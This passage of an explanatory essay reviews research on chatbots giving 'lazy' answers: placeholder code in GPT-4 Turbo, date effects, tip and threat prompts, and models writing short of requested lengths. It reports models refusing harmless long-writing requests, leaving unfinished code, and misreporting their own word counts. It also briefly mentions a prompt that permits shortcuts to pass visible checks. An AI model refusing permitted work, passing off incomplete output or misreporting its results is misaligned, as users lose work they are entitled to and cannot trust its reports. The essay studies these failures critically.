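A company can also serve something different under the same name. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) questioned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 every day through its chat interface. On days when the model gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026, its comments averaged 82.5 characters. When it gave January, they averaged 71.0. The paper infers that a different model or configuration was probably answering on some days, which an ordinary user could not have noticed without asking the model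 about itself. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic confirmed that faults in its product had caused complaints about its programming agent, Claude Code. OpenAI's statement makes a change of weights after 11 November 2023 unlikely, but it doesn't rule out these other kinds of change.

### The winter break hypothesis

One user replied to OpenAI's post of 8 December by wondering whether language models get seasonal depression. Another user, Mike Swoopskee, offered a version that became popular. He suggested that the model might have learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year, according to Science Times' *AI Experiencing Mental Health Issues* (2023).

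ChatGPT's system prompt included the current date, which could affect its answers as any other line there could. If people write less thoroughly in December, and enough of the training data carries dates, a model could learn to give shorter, less thorough answers when its prompt contains a December date. The model would not have to be tired or want a holiday. The computer scientist Matei Zaharia told CIO Dive that such an effect was possible, though he found it a little surprising. Asking a model to write as a physics professor can have a similar effect, because the model then draws on the kind of text that professors write.

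Rob Lynch, who worked for a legal data company, tested the idea on 11 December. He repeatedly asked GPT-4 Turbo to write the same machine learning code without ready-made libraries. He gave the month as May in one system prompt and as December in the other, and collected 477 answers for each. The mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December. He didn't name the unit, but it was presumably characters, because the May mean exceeds the 4,096 tokens that the model could produce in one answer.

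Lynch compared the two averages with a t-test, which accounts for how much individual answers vary, and reported p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the month made no difference, a gap this large would appear less than once in four million such experiments.

That makes a fluke of sampling very unlikely, but the December answers were only 4.9% shorter. Lynch's p-value implies a standard deviation of about 630 characters, three times the gap between the averages. If the lengths followed a bell curve, a random December answer would be shorter than a random May answer about 59% of the time. Krishnan's table, which stopped after three lines, was missing far more than 5% of its content.

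Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't follow a bell curve, as the t-test assumes (DailyAI, *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*). This matters less with 477 answers in each group, because averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve even when the individual values don't. A bigger problem was that Arawjo couldn't reproduce the result. He also thought the difference was too small for users to notice, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*.

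CIO Dive reported that some other users also had trouble reproducing the effect, but a small test can easily miss it. If the effect was as large as Lynch measured, a test with 50 answers for each month would miss it about six times in ten.

### Why May and December are not enough

Zaharia thought the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Lynch's p-value makes that unlikely for the 954 answers he collected, but his choice of dates could also have produced a difference by chance. Any small change to a system prompt may alter the length of the answers, so May and December might differ for reasons unrelated to winter.

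*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six open models on the same questions under nine dates between 2024 and 2026. The models ran with settings that produce identical answers to identical prompts, so any difference came from the date. Changing the date changed the length of an answer by an average of 5% in the steadiest model and 27% in the least steady. These are changes in single answers, some longer and some shorter, so they aren't directly comparable with Lynch's averages. But Lynch used only one task, and a 5% gap between two dates on one task is not surprising.

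Different models were also sensitive to different dates. January dates shifted the output of one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, five times as much as the median date did. Someone who had tested that model only on January and May dates might have proposed a hypothesis about January.

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, came closer to testing for a seasonal effect. They ran nine models on every date of 2024 and recorded how many questions each answered correctly. If the models had all learned a December slump from human writing, their scores should have dipped together. On multiple-choice questions, two models' scores moved in the same direction on a given date only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. Scores also showed no general trend over the year. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, tested separately, varied by up to 4% within a single week of December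 2025.

This is evidence against a general loss of ability in winter, but not against shorter answers, because the researchers read each multiple-choice answer from a single token, so a model could not stop early.

A proper test of the winter break hypothesis would keep the model fixed and use many different tasks, with several dates from every month and hundreds of answers for each. If the hypothesis is right, December answers should generally be shorter than those for other months. Researchers could check this without assuming a bell curve by shuffling the month labels thousands of times and counting how often a gap at least as large appears by chance. They should also count missing functions or rows, since a shorter program may still be complete. If imitation is the cause, other holidays might also shorten answers, such as those to French prompts dated August, when much of France is away.

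Even if the effect of a December date were confirmed, it would not explain the episode, because Wensing and Krishnan were complaining in November, before any such date had appeared in ChatGPT's system prompt.

### The January model and what OpenAI left unexplained

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, gpt-4-0125-preview. It was meant to complete tasks such as writing code more thoroughly and to reduce cases of "laziness", a word OpenAI put in quotation marks. The announcement included no measurements of the improvement, but programmers outside the company soon tested the old and new versions on refactoring, which means reorganising existing code.

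On 4 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4 had "had a slow start on its new year's resolutions" but should now be "much less lazy". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be 'much less lazy' in future* and Nagpaul covered the post. Altman joked in the users' terms and didn't give a cause either.

OpenAI's announced remedy was a new model, so the gaps probably came at least partly from how OpenAI had trained the old one. The company never said what in the training was responsible, or how many of the complaints came from the software bug. The Decoder mentions a theory that OpenAI had cut costs by distilling GPT-4 Turbo, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive one, and that some abilities were lost as a result. That theory was meant to explain why GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer problems on coding tests, and it fits less well with Mollick's impression that the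 model still knew what to do. One forum user saw similar behaviour in the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model. If that user was right, OpenAI may have trained both models in a way that encouraged gaps.

The word "lazy" described the gaps well. Someone who thought of GPT-4 Turbo as a lazy programmer would have expected it to write the interesting part of a long program and leave the repetitive part to the user, and would often have been right. But "getting lazier" suggested that its willingness was declining from week to week, and there is no good evidence of that after 11 November. The phrase also encouraged people to look for something that might have reduced the model's motivation, such as the time of year.

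Comparing GPT-4 Turbo with the original GPT-4 would have been more useful. Semafor passed on a tip that frustrated users could switch to ChatGPT Classic, which still ran the older model. In any month, a user could have sent the same 20 requests to both models, several times each, to find out whether GPT-4 Turbo left more gaps in its answers.

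## Tips, threats and file formats as remedies for unfinished code

In the winter of 2023, users tried to get GPT-4 Turbo to write complete code by offering it tips, or by claiming that they had no hands and couldn't type the missing lines themselves. If the model left gaps to avoid effort, a good enough reason should have led it to fill them in.

That December, the programmer Paul Gauthier tested whether such pleas worked. Gauthier makes Aider, a program that lets a language model edit a software project's files. He was also trying another remedy, asking the model for the same edits in a different file format.

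### Gauthier's refactoring test

In a chat window, a placeholder is a nuisance, but a programmer can usually tell which code it stands for. Aider applies the model's edits automatically, so it would write the placeholder into the file where working code should be:

```
def set_cookie(request, response):
    # ... include original method body ...
```

Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* explains how Gauthier set out to provoke such comments. On the 133 short Python exercises he already used, GPT-4 Turbo typically left gaps in only two or three, which had the most code and involved refactoring, so he searched nine popular open-source projects for longer refactoring tasks and found 89. In each, the model had to take a long function out of a class (a unit that groups related functions) and make it stand alone. He picked functions that needed almost no changes, so the job was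 little more than cut and paste.

A test checked for missing code by counting the nodes in the file's syntax tree, the structure Python builds from a program before running it. The function had to have about as many nodes after the move as before, and the class had to shrink by about that number. Comments don't appear in the syntax tree, so a function with only a placeholder comment in place of its code would fail. Gauthier called this a sanity check, because it doesn't establish that the moved code still works.

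Until then, Aider had asked for each edit as two blocks of text, the passage to find and the passage to put in its place. The new format was the unified diff, which programmers use to show how two versions of a file differ. A minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign marks a line to add:

```
@@ ... @@
 def total(prices):
-    return sum(prices)
+    return round(sum(prices), 2)
```

The November version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% in the old format and 61% with diffs, and the number of tasks with placeholder comments fell from 12 to 4. Gauthier also tried telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and had been traumatised by truncated code. This lowered the score in both formats. Prompts about being tireless and diligent helped much less than diffs.

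A lazy programmer should have reacted the other way round, with a reason to work harder for $2,000 but little reason to care about the format, because a diff saves no typing. In either format, the model has to write out the whole function twice, once to remove it and once to add it elsewhere. Aider then turns each section of a diff back into a passage to find and a passage to replace it with.

The tip's failure is weaker evidence than the format's success. A model never receives the money, and a lazy translator would also ignore a client's promises if she knew they were empty. Gauthier's plea also combined four claims, so nobody can tell which of them did the harm.

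The "3X" in the article's title refers to the fall from 12 tasks with placeholders to 4, but most of the improvement in the score must have come from something else. The model passed about 18 of the 89 tasks in the old format and 54 with diffs. The disappearance of placeholders could explain at most 12 of those 36 extra passes, even if the model passed every task where one disappeared. In the other tasks, the old format may have led to edits that Aider couldn't apply, or the model may have dropped code without leaving a comment.

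Gauthier also tested GPT-4 from June 2023, the kind of older model users were comparing with GPT-4 Turbo. It scored 26% in the old format and 59% with diffs, although 28% of the files were too long for its context window. It therefore passed about 36% and 82% of the files it could read. Those files were shorter and presumably easier, but the older model evidently had some of the same trouble.

Gauthier's explanation is that a diff looks like data for a program to read, whereas an ordinary answer is addressed to a person. Tutorials and forum answers often contain placeholders because a human reader can fill in the rest. The software that applies diffs is rigid, so the diffs in a model's training data probably contain few such gaps. On this account, GPT-4 Turbo had learned one habit for explaining code to people and another for writing diffs, and the requested format determined which it followed.

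He advised programmers to "have empathy for GPT" and to imagine typing the edits by hand in a given format. This is also folk psychology, and it served him well, but it attributes difficulties to the model rather than desires. A programmer who considers which formats would be awkward to write will choose a simple one, while one who considers what the model wants may offer it a tip.

### Other models and other formats

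In January 2024, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 Turbo that was meant to reduce "laziness". Gauthier's benchmark suggested that the new version was lazier. A user of the code editor Cursor reported this result on its forum but gave no scores. All of Gauthier's tasks involved moving existing code, so the new version may still have left fewer gaps in programs it wrote from scratch.

Diffs don't suit every model either. In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) gave models the old and new versions of 1,000 pieces of real code and asked them to write out the changes. GPT-4o's edits reproduced the new version exactly 41% of the time with unified diffs and 73% with search-and-replace blocks, the kind of format Gauthier had moved away from. The newer GPT-4.1 scored 81% with diffs and 95% with search-and-replace, but its smallest variant scored 50% with diffs and only 7% with search-and-replace.

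When the prompt didn't describe the format, GPT-4.1 often wrote its edits in a different one that OpenAI had trained it on. Describing the unified diff format raised its share of exact results from 34% to 76%. The models were given the finished code, so this tested their accuracy, not whether they would write a long program in full. But it supports the idea that a model's success with a format depends heavily on its training. If so, Gauthier's remedy worked partly because of how GPT-4 Turbo was trained.

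Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) write in *To Diff or Not to Diff?* that current models still either rewrite a whole file or resort to "lazy coding" with informal placeholders. Leaving out unchanged code can be sensible, because rewriting a long file to change one line is slow and expensive, but software can't tell exactly which code a placeholder stands for. The researchers trained small models to write either the full code or a precise diff made of whole blocks or functions, whichever was shorter. On long files, this cut cost and delay by over 30% with about the same accuracy.

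Complaints about newer coding agents sometimes use "lazy" for a different fault. *agent copy pasta* describes a benchmark in which agents have to extend their own programs repeatedly, and calls them "exceptionally lazy" because they don't refactor when they should. A check for missing code, like Gauthier's, wouldn't catch this, because such an agent may deliver every function the user asked for and still leave a program that is hard to maintain.

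### Models that rate their own motivation

Gauthier's plea appealed to a model's motives, which assumes that it has some. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) looked for those motives. They gave five models 1,305 tasks, from writing programs to planning holidays, and asked the models to rate their motivation for each one on a scale up to 100. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small open ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

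The ratings covered the whole scale, tending to be high for programming tasks and low for repetitive ones. When asked to count from one to a billion, a model wrote that it was "Not motivated due to the repetitive and time-intensive nature". A user who suspects laziness imagines the model thinking something close to this at the thirteenth dictionary entry. The ratings were also fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between the original answers and those given when the researchers asked the same question again in a new session.

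Each model then did each task in a separate session. GPT-4o judged the answers on seven scales from 1 to 7, including quality, completeness and apparent effort. The average of these scores correlated with self-rated motivation at 0.33 to 0.41, depending on how and when the researchers asked for the rating. Answer length correlated with it at only 0.18 to 0.30. The motivation ratings therefore account for 11% to 17% of the variation in judged performance and 3% to 9% of the variation in length.

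Some of this correlation probably has nothing to do with motivation. The tasks included 169 that required physical action and 70 that a model should decline on legal or ethical grounds. "Physical", "illegal" and "unethical" were among the most typical words in the explanations for very low ratings. If a model gives a low rating to a task it can't or won't do, and the judge then gives its refusal a low score, both numbers will be low even if the model doesn't lack enthusiasm. The same applies to counting to a billion, which no model could do in the 1,000 tokens allowed for an answer. Recalculating the correlation without such tasks would show how much of it remains.

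The models also tended to choose tasks that they had rated higher in a separate session. The researchers presented 1,500 pairs of tasks and told each model to choose one task from each pair and do it, though the software stopped the model once it had chosen. On average, the chosen task had the higher rating in only 58% of pairs, and the average gap in ratings between the chosen and the rejected task was 12 points.

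### Ten ways to motivate or discourage a model

Nahum and colleagues then put one of ten short messages before each task. Eight were meant to motivate the model, for instance by promising it $1,000, threatening it with punishment or encouraging it. Two were meant to discourage it, one by presenting the task as meaningless and the other by presenting it as futile, ending with "there is no point in trying hard". As a control, the models also did every task with no message. The table gives averages across the five models for eight of the conditions.

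| Message | Self-rated motivation before the task | Judged performance (1–7) | Judged effort (1–7) | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 | 5.56 | 541 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.34 | 5.58 | 521 |
| $1,000 reward | 82.4 | 5.22 | 5.42 | 523 |
| Possible loss of money | 91.3 | 5.18 | 5.43 | 569 |
| Legacy | 79.2 | 5.15 | 5.20 | 412 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 4.96 | 411 |
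| Futility | 68.1 | 5.16 | 5.38 | 465 |
| Meaninglessness | 55.5 | 5.00 | 5.08 | 381 |

Both discouraging messages lowered judged effort and shortened the answers in all five models. Calling the task meaningless made answers 30% shorter on average. The motivating messages raised the self-ratings but rarely improved the work. Of the 40 combinations of a motivating message and a model, five significantly raised judged effort and only one, an appeal to competition with Gemini, significantly raised overall performance.

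The $1,000 reward made every model rate itself as more motivated, but every model then did the work slightly worse. Threatening punishment also lowered performance in all five models. The threat had the worst average in the table, mostly because Llama's score fell from 5.28 to 3.75. Excluding Llama, the message about meaninglessness lowered performance the most.

The models did respond to the money. When the researchers attached the reward to one task in a pair, the models chose that task 81% of the time, instead of about half the time. When they called one task futile, the models chose it only 12.5% of the time. So an offer of money can change what a model picks and how it describes itself without improving its work. With a lazy person, one would expect money to affect the work more than the choices or self-description, since the point of a bribe is to get the work done.

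The 1,000-token limit may have hidden some benefits. Gemini's answers averaged 761 tokens without any message, and the possible loss of money raised the average to 845. Many of these answers must have come close to the limit, and an answer cut off there would lose marks for completeness. But the limit can't explain why the reward also failed with Mistral, whose answers averaged about 450 tokens.

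### Motives, instructions or imitation

Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models "behave as if" they have motivation, and that motivation is a coherent construct linking the models' reports, choices, effort and performance. They make no claim about inner experience, and whether such regularities could amount to real motives is a philosophical question. But the results in the table cast doubt on the construct even as a way of predicting unfinished work. Messages that raised the ratings did not usually raise performance, as they should have if motivation linked the two.

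A simpler explanation for the effect of discouragement is that models treat it as an instruction. Developers train models to follow instructions in prompts, and a model that interprets "no point in trying hard" as a request for a quick answer will write a shorter one, much as it would after "keep it brief". The promise of $1,000 contains no comparable instruction, which would explain why the futility message shortened answers while the reward did little to lengthen them.

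GPT-4o's results fit this explanation rather well. After being told that a task was futile, it rated its motivation higher than before, at 85.8 instead of 81.6, yet its answers became 6% shorter. The message therefore seems to have worked as an instruction rather than by lowering the model's motivation. The threat of punishment is harder to explain this way, because it is hardly a request to write less. Perhaps it made some models cautious or distracted them from the task.

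Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing each half of the futility message separately. Some tasks would include only the claim that effort makes no difference, and others only the advice not to try hard. If the claim alone shortens answers just as much, the model is responding to more than advice. Researchers could also add "answer in full" to both versions. A later, clearer instruction should override an instruction to be quick, but a real loss of motivation might persist.

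Alternatively, the models may be imitating people, as in the winter break hypothesis, by copying the half-hearted work of people who had been told that it didn't matter. Nahum and colleagues have some evidence for this. They asked 162 people how motivated either a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do each of 60 tasks. The models' self-ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of other people, and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, as people expected a human to, although no chatbot can do this.

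Imitation explains the self-ratings better than it explains the work. People who are offered money usually try harder, so a model copying them should have tried harder too. *Artificial Effort* (2026) describes an experiment that could test this directly, in which a model gets its instructions with or without an offer of money, and with or without a human persona. If models imitate people's response to pay, the offer should make more difference when the model is playing a human.

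The two explanations can both be right, since a model may learn from human writing what a user who says "no point in trying hard" wants. Neither requires the model to be saving effort, and both are reasons to avoid telling a model that a job is hopeless or unimportant. A frustrated user who types "you'll probably stop halfway again, so whatever" may make the model more likely to stop halfway.

All five models came out in 2024 or early 2025, and they answer without the long reasoning that newer models often do first. The results may not apply to newer models, because a prompt about effort could change how much they reason as well as how much they write.

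### Tips and threats in other tests

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models "tend to do better if you threaten them". Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested this at the Wharton School with two sets of multiple-choice questions, 198 in PhD-level biology, physics and chemistry and 100 in engineering. They tried eight additions to the plain prompt on five models, and asked each question 25 times in each condition.

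The additions to the prompt included tips of $1,000 and a trillion dollars, and threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. Each set of questions had 40 comparisons with the plain prompt. Five showed a significant difference on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions. Chance would produce about two in each set. But most of the effects were small, and some raised accuracy while others lowered it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that the answer was very important to the user's career lowered its accuracy on the science questions by four percentage points.

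The largest effects weren't good evidence of motivation either. One prompt was an email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed, and some of Gemini's answers were about the email instead of the question. Another prompt cast the model as an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the engineering questions by nearly ten points but had no comparable effect on the other four models. That prompt also told the model to complete the task fully, so the story may not have caused the improvement.

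On individual questions, the additions raised accuracy by up to 36 points and lowered it by up to 35. This could be why so many people believe a particular threat works. A user who adds one and gets a better answer can't tell whether the threat caused the improvement. With 25 attempts per question and thousands of comparisons, luck alone will produce some swings of this size.

Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect test of laziness, because a one-letter answer can't be left unfinished. Four of the five models also answered without a separate reasoning stage, so they had little opportunity to try harder. The fifth, OpenAI's o4-mini, does reason before it answers, and only one of its 16 comparisons was significant.

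Emotional wording has similarly modest effects. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, 2026) put sentences expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks and usually found only small changes in accuracy. Making the emotion more extreme added little, and sentences written by graduate students had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. Effects varied more on questions about social situations, where someone's feelings might be relevant to the answer.

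Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, found that positive emotional prompts made answers more accurate but also more sycophantic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts, so an emotional plea could change what a model computes without getting it to write the missing functions.

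Emotional prompts are also easy to confuse with instructions. *Under Pressure* (2026) compares how small models that have attempted a programming problem respond to messages intended to be calm, urgent, shaming and so on. The "pressure" message includes the sentence "A narrow shortcut is acceptable if it gets the visible checks green." A model that then takes a shortcut may only be doing what the message allowed.

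### Fear, trust and a method for debugging

An experiment on debugging is more relevant to the complaint about unfinished code, because an agent can stop looking for faults too early. A popular collection of prompts threatens coding agents with replacement to make them thorough. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) compared prompts in this style with NoPUA, which tells the agent that its user trusts its judgement. Claude Sonnet 4 worked on nine tasks based on real bugs, five times with each prompt and five times with neither.

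With no added prompt, the agent took an average of 27.6 steps across the nine tasks and found 38.6 problems that the task descriptions hadn't mentioned. With threats, it took 30.8 steps and found 42.4 such problems, which wasn't a significant improvement. With NoPUA, the trust-based prompt, it took 48.0 steps and found 48.2, both significant increases over no added prompt. It didn't find significantly more of these problems with NoPUA than with threats. Five runs are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from threats.

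WUJI describes the result as trust succeeding where fear failed, but NoPUA also includes a five-step debugging method and a framework for moving from the immediate task to the whole system. The threatening prompt called for thoroughness too, with phrases such as "Exhaust ALL options", but gave the agent no comparable method. WUJI acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of NoPUA's parts, and at one point attributes its effect to "structured methodology" rather than "emotional valence alone". An obvious next test would be to give an agent the five steps without the trusting language.

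The results also warrant caution because WUJI designed NoPUA, chose the tasks and decided which problems counted as unmentioned. The figures for an earlier round of the experiment list 33 problems in total for NoPUA and 51 unmentioned problems. Both can't be right if the total includes the unmentioned problems, as WUJI says it does.

Tests on newer models have mostly concerned other behaviour. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) examines when models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 manipulate others, and concludes that stating an incentive in a prompt isn't enough to make a model act on it. Developers who want different behaviour have to change the reward signal or the structure of the task. Gauthier had no access to GPT-4 Turbo's training, but he could change the format it had to use for its edits, and this reduced the missing code more than promising it a $2,000 tip did.

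## Requests for long texts and learned habits of length

Gauthier had to analyse a file's syntax tree to find out whether GPT-4 Turbo had dropped code. When a user asks for a text of a certain length, a word count is enough to check the result. In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models for texts of 16 to 8,192 words and counted the words in each response.

Their benchmark starts from 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, which call for summaries, reasoning, creative writing or answers to open questions. Combining each task with ten lengths and three kinds of instruction ("equal to", "at most" and "at least") gives 10,800 requests. For "equal to" requests, the score depends on *d*, the actual length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length. An answer that is too short scores 100·e^(5*d*), and one that is too long scores 100·e^(−2*d*). Short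 answers are penalized more because a user can cut a long text more easily than extend a short one. An answer of half the requested length gets 8 points, and one of twice the length gets 14.

On these requests, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60 points. The scoring is strict, since an answer only 10% too short gets 61. But for long texts the shortfall was large even allowing for that. The table shows roughly how many words four models wrote in English, calculated from their average deviations and rounded to the nearest 50.

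| Words requested | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 550 | 950 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 650 | 950 | 1,150 | 1,050 | 900 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 500 | 900 | 1,600 | 2,600 | 4,250 |
| o3-mini | 500 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 4,250 | 1,650 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote about 1,000 words whether the request was for 1,024 words or 8,192. When the request was for 512, both wrote more than they had to, which someone trying to save effort would have no reason to do. The results look more like a habit of writing up to about 1,000 words.

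Output caps explain little of the shortfall. The researchers set the cap at 65,536 tokens, or at the model's maximum if that was lower. In a separate test with requests for up to 32,768 words, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Qwen models reached their caps, but the other models that fell short stopped well before theirs.

### Declining to write 8,192 words

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score, 75.4, and kept close to the requested length up to 4,096 words. At 8,192 words it often refused, in one case replying, "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to produce an output that long." Zhang and colleagues call this a "lazy generation strategy" and distinguish two kinds. In a direct refusal, the model writes almost nothing relevant. In a "refusal with attempt", it describes the full text as impractical and writes an outline, a summary or an opening instead. Both kinds were rare up to 2,048 words. At 8,192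 words they made up more than 10% of answers on average, and nearly half for o3-mini and its predecessor o1-mini.

When a model turns down a large job but does a smaller one well, the sudden change looks more like a learned rule about which requests to accept than like laziness. A writer reluctant to produce 8,000 words would probably also try to write less than requested when asked for about 4,000, but o3-mini wrote slightly more than the 4,096 words requested.

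The 10% figure needs care because the researchers searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "a single response", then sorted the matches by whether they reached 100 words. A long story in which one character says "I'm sorry" to another would therefore count as a refusal with attempt. The search would also miss a story that stops after 1,000 words without using one of these phrases, and GPT-4o's averages suggest that this was much more common.

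At first, the researchers suspected that OpenAI's safety training had taught its models to decline long requests, even harmless ones. They then tested four base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained further to act as assistants. When asked for 8,192 words, the base models averaged between 567 and 1,090, and they sometimes refused. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the problem mainly begins in this first stage of training, perhaps because it includes too few long texts. That may be right, but the researchers put example answers in the prompts to get the base models to respond like assistants, and the length of those examples could have influenced the result.

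### Misjudged length

The researchers also asked the models for a word count at the end of each text. Models that fell short of a long target tended to report more words than they had written. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported whatever number the user had requested. It may have lost track of the length, or the requested number may just have been the most likely one to appear at the end of the text. Either way, its report is poor evidence that it knew the text was too short.

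Some models can draft and count in a separate reasoning stage before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 466 words of reasoning to produce one sentence of exactly 16 words. It used 5,910 words of reasoning when asked for a 1,024-word story. It wrote that its draft was exactly the right length, but the final story had 1,088 words. Laziness doesn't explain these errors, since the model reasoned at length and wrote more than requested.

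Outlines helped a lot with long texts. The researchers wrote outlines by hand, similar to a book's table of contents, and let four models refine them before writing 8,192 words. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 1.7 to 71.9 and DeepSeek-V3's from 6.1 to 76.4. The models still had to write the same number of words, so the outlines didn't save them effort. But the outlines both split the text into chapters of a more usual length and supplied material, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

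### GPT-4o's 326 words

Ma and Liu ran a much smaller experiment in December 2025. They asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word analysis, and it wrote 326 words. When they added a system instruction to be as detailed, exhaustive and lengthy as possible, it wrote 988. A DeepSeek model went from 130 words to 712.

The result suggests that GPT-4o could have written the full analysis the first time, but it is weaker evidence about why the model didn't. The experiment had only three prompts, and the results give a single word count for each answer. When they added the instruction, the researchers also raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, from 0 to about 0.7. Either change could have lengthened the answer. On another prompt, which asked for a list of challenges in aligning AI with human values, GPT-4o wrote slightly less with the added instruction, 269 words instead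 of 299.

If the instruction made the difference, it did so without offering the model anything in return or adding information about the required length, which was already in the prompt. Perhaps words such as "exhaustive" appear with long texts more reliably than a number does. Ma and Liu suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to be concise and overdid it, but they could not test this.

### Newer models and their usual lengths

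By early 2026, some models had largely stopped writing too little when asked for several thousand words. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had five models write stories from 10,272 prompts, each with an approximate target length. The targets averaged 6,242 words.

| Model | Average words written | Share of stories within 10% of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,817 | 38.4% |
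| GPT-5.4 | 6,651 | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3,274 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3,155 | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,946 | 12.8% |

The output caps were at least 65,536 tokens, far more than any of these averages required, and the models refused only 24 of more than 51,000 stories. Three of the models still wrote about half the requested length.

GPT-5.4 was within 10% of the target less often than any other model, and its typical error was 40%, although its average looks good. Its median story length was 6,515 words, while half the targets were 5,000 words or less. One explanation is that GPT-5.4 tended to write about 6,500 words whatever the target, which made many stories too long and others too short. The same habit might have seemed lazy to a user who wanted 12,000 words and long-winded to one who wanted 3,000.

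Other tests suggest that each model has its own usual length of response. *MA-Bench* (2026) set a limit of 3,000 words for planning briefs. All 50 of GPT-6 Astra's briefs were between 2,146 and 2,504 words long. Claude Opus 5 averaged 3,654 words and exceeded the limit in 27 of its 30 briefs.

A word limit can even make answers longer. According to *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 422 words on 28 topics when the prompt gave no limit, and 881 when it gave a limit of 1,000. If the model had been trying to do as little as possible, the limit should have made no difference, since it didn't require any extra words. The answers probably grew because a prompt that mentions 1,000 words resembles prompts that people answer with about 1,000 words.

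### The arithmetic of stopping

These usual lengths are examples of a length prior. A simplified model shows how sensitive long answers are to it. If a response has the same chance *p* of ending at every token, its chance of reaching *n* tokens is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance of ending at each token | Average length | Reach 100 tokens | Reach 1,000 tokens | Reach 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 tokens | 82% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
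| 0.1% | 1,000 tokens | 90% | 37% | 13.5% |

If a company accidentally doubled the model's chance of stopping at each token from 0.1% to 0.2%, users who wanted a paragraph would hardly notice. Users who needed 2,000 tokens would get them about once in 55 attempts instead of once in seven, and might well conclude that the model had lost interest in long jobs.

In practice, the chance that a model ends its text varies from token to token and depends on how much it has already written. If the chance were constant and the average length the same, only about 6% of GPT-6 Astra's briefs would have fallen between 2,146 and 2,504 words, but all 50 did. So its chance of ending must have stayed very low for most of the brief and risen steeply near the usual length.

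Asking for a longer text can make a model write more before it stops, but only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues varied only the word count requested in the prompt and measured how likely several open models were to produce the end token. For Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, that probability generally fell as the requested length rose to 2,048 words, and the answers became longer. When the prompt asked for more than that, the pattern broke down and often reversed.

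Software can also change these probabilities directly. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models for texts of 100 sections. On average, GPT-4o mini wrote seven sections and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two. Adjusting a smaller model's token scores as it wrote, without further training, increased the average length of its output by 148%.

Machine translation programs had trouble with length long before chatbots did. Stahlberg and Byrne found in 2019 that a translation model could give its best score to an empty translation. Such a model scores a translation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Each probability is at most 1, so adding words tends to lower the score. A program could therefore leave out a whole sentence because shorter translations tended to score higher.

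### How training sets the usual length

Companies turn a base model into an assistant partly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on example answers. Yushi Bai and colleagues, who released the LongWriter models in 2024, attributed short outputs to a lack of long examples at this stage. They fine-tuned existing models on long texts written by other models, and the fine-tuned models could produce texts of more than 10,000 words.

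The *LIFEBENCH* results support their explanation, and also show that the training made the model write too much when asked for shorter texts. Asked for 8,192 words in English, GLM-4-9B-Chat wrote about 2,150 and the LongWriter version wrote about 5,650. Asked for 1,024, the original wrote about 950 and the LongWriter version about 1,800. Averaged over all lengths, the LongWriter version scored 37.4 on "equal to" requests, compared with 35.2 for the original. The long examples had given the model a habit of writing longer texts, but had hardly improved its ability to write the requested length.

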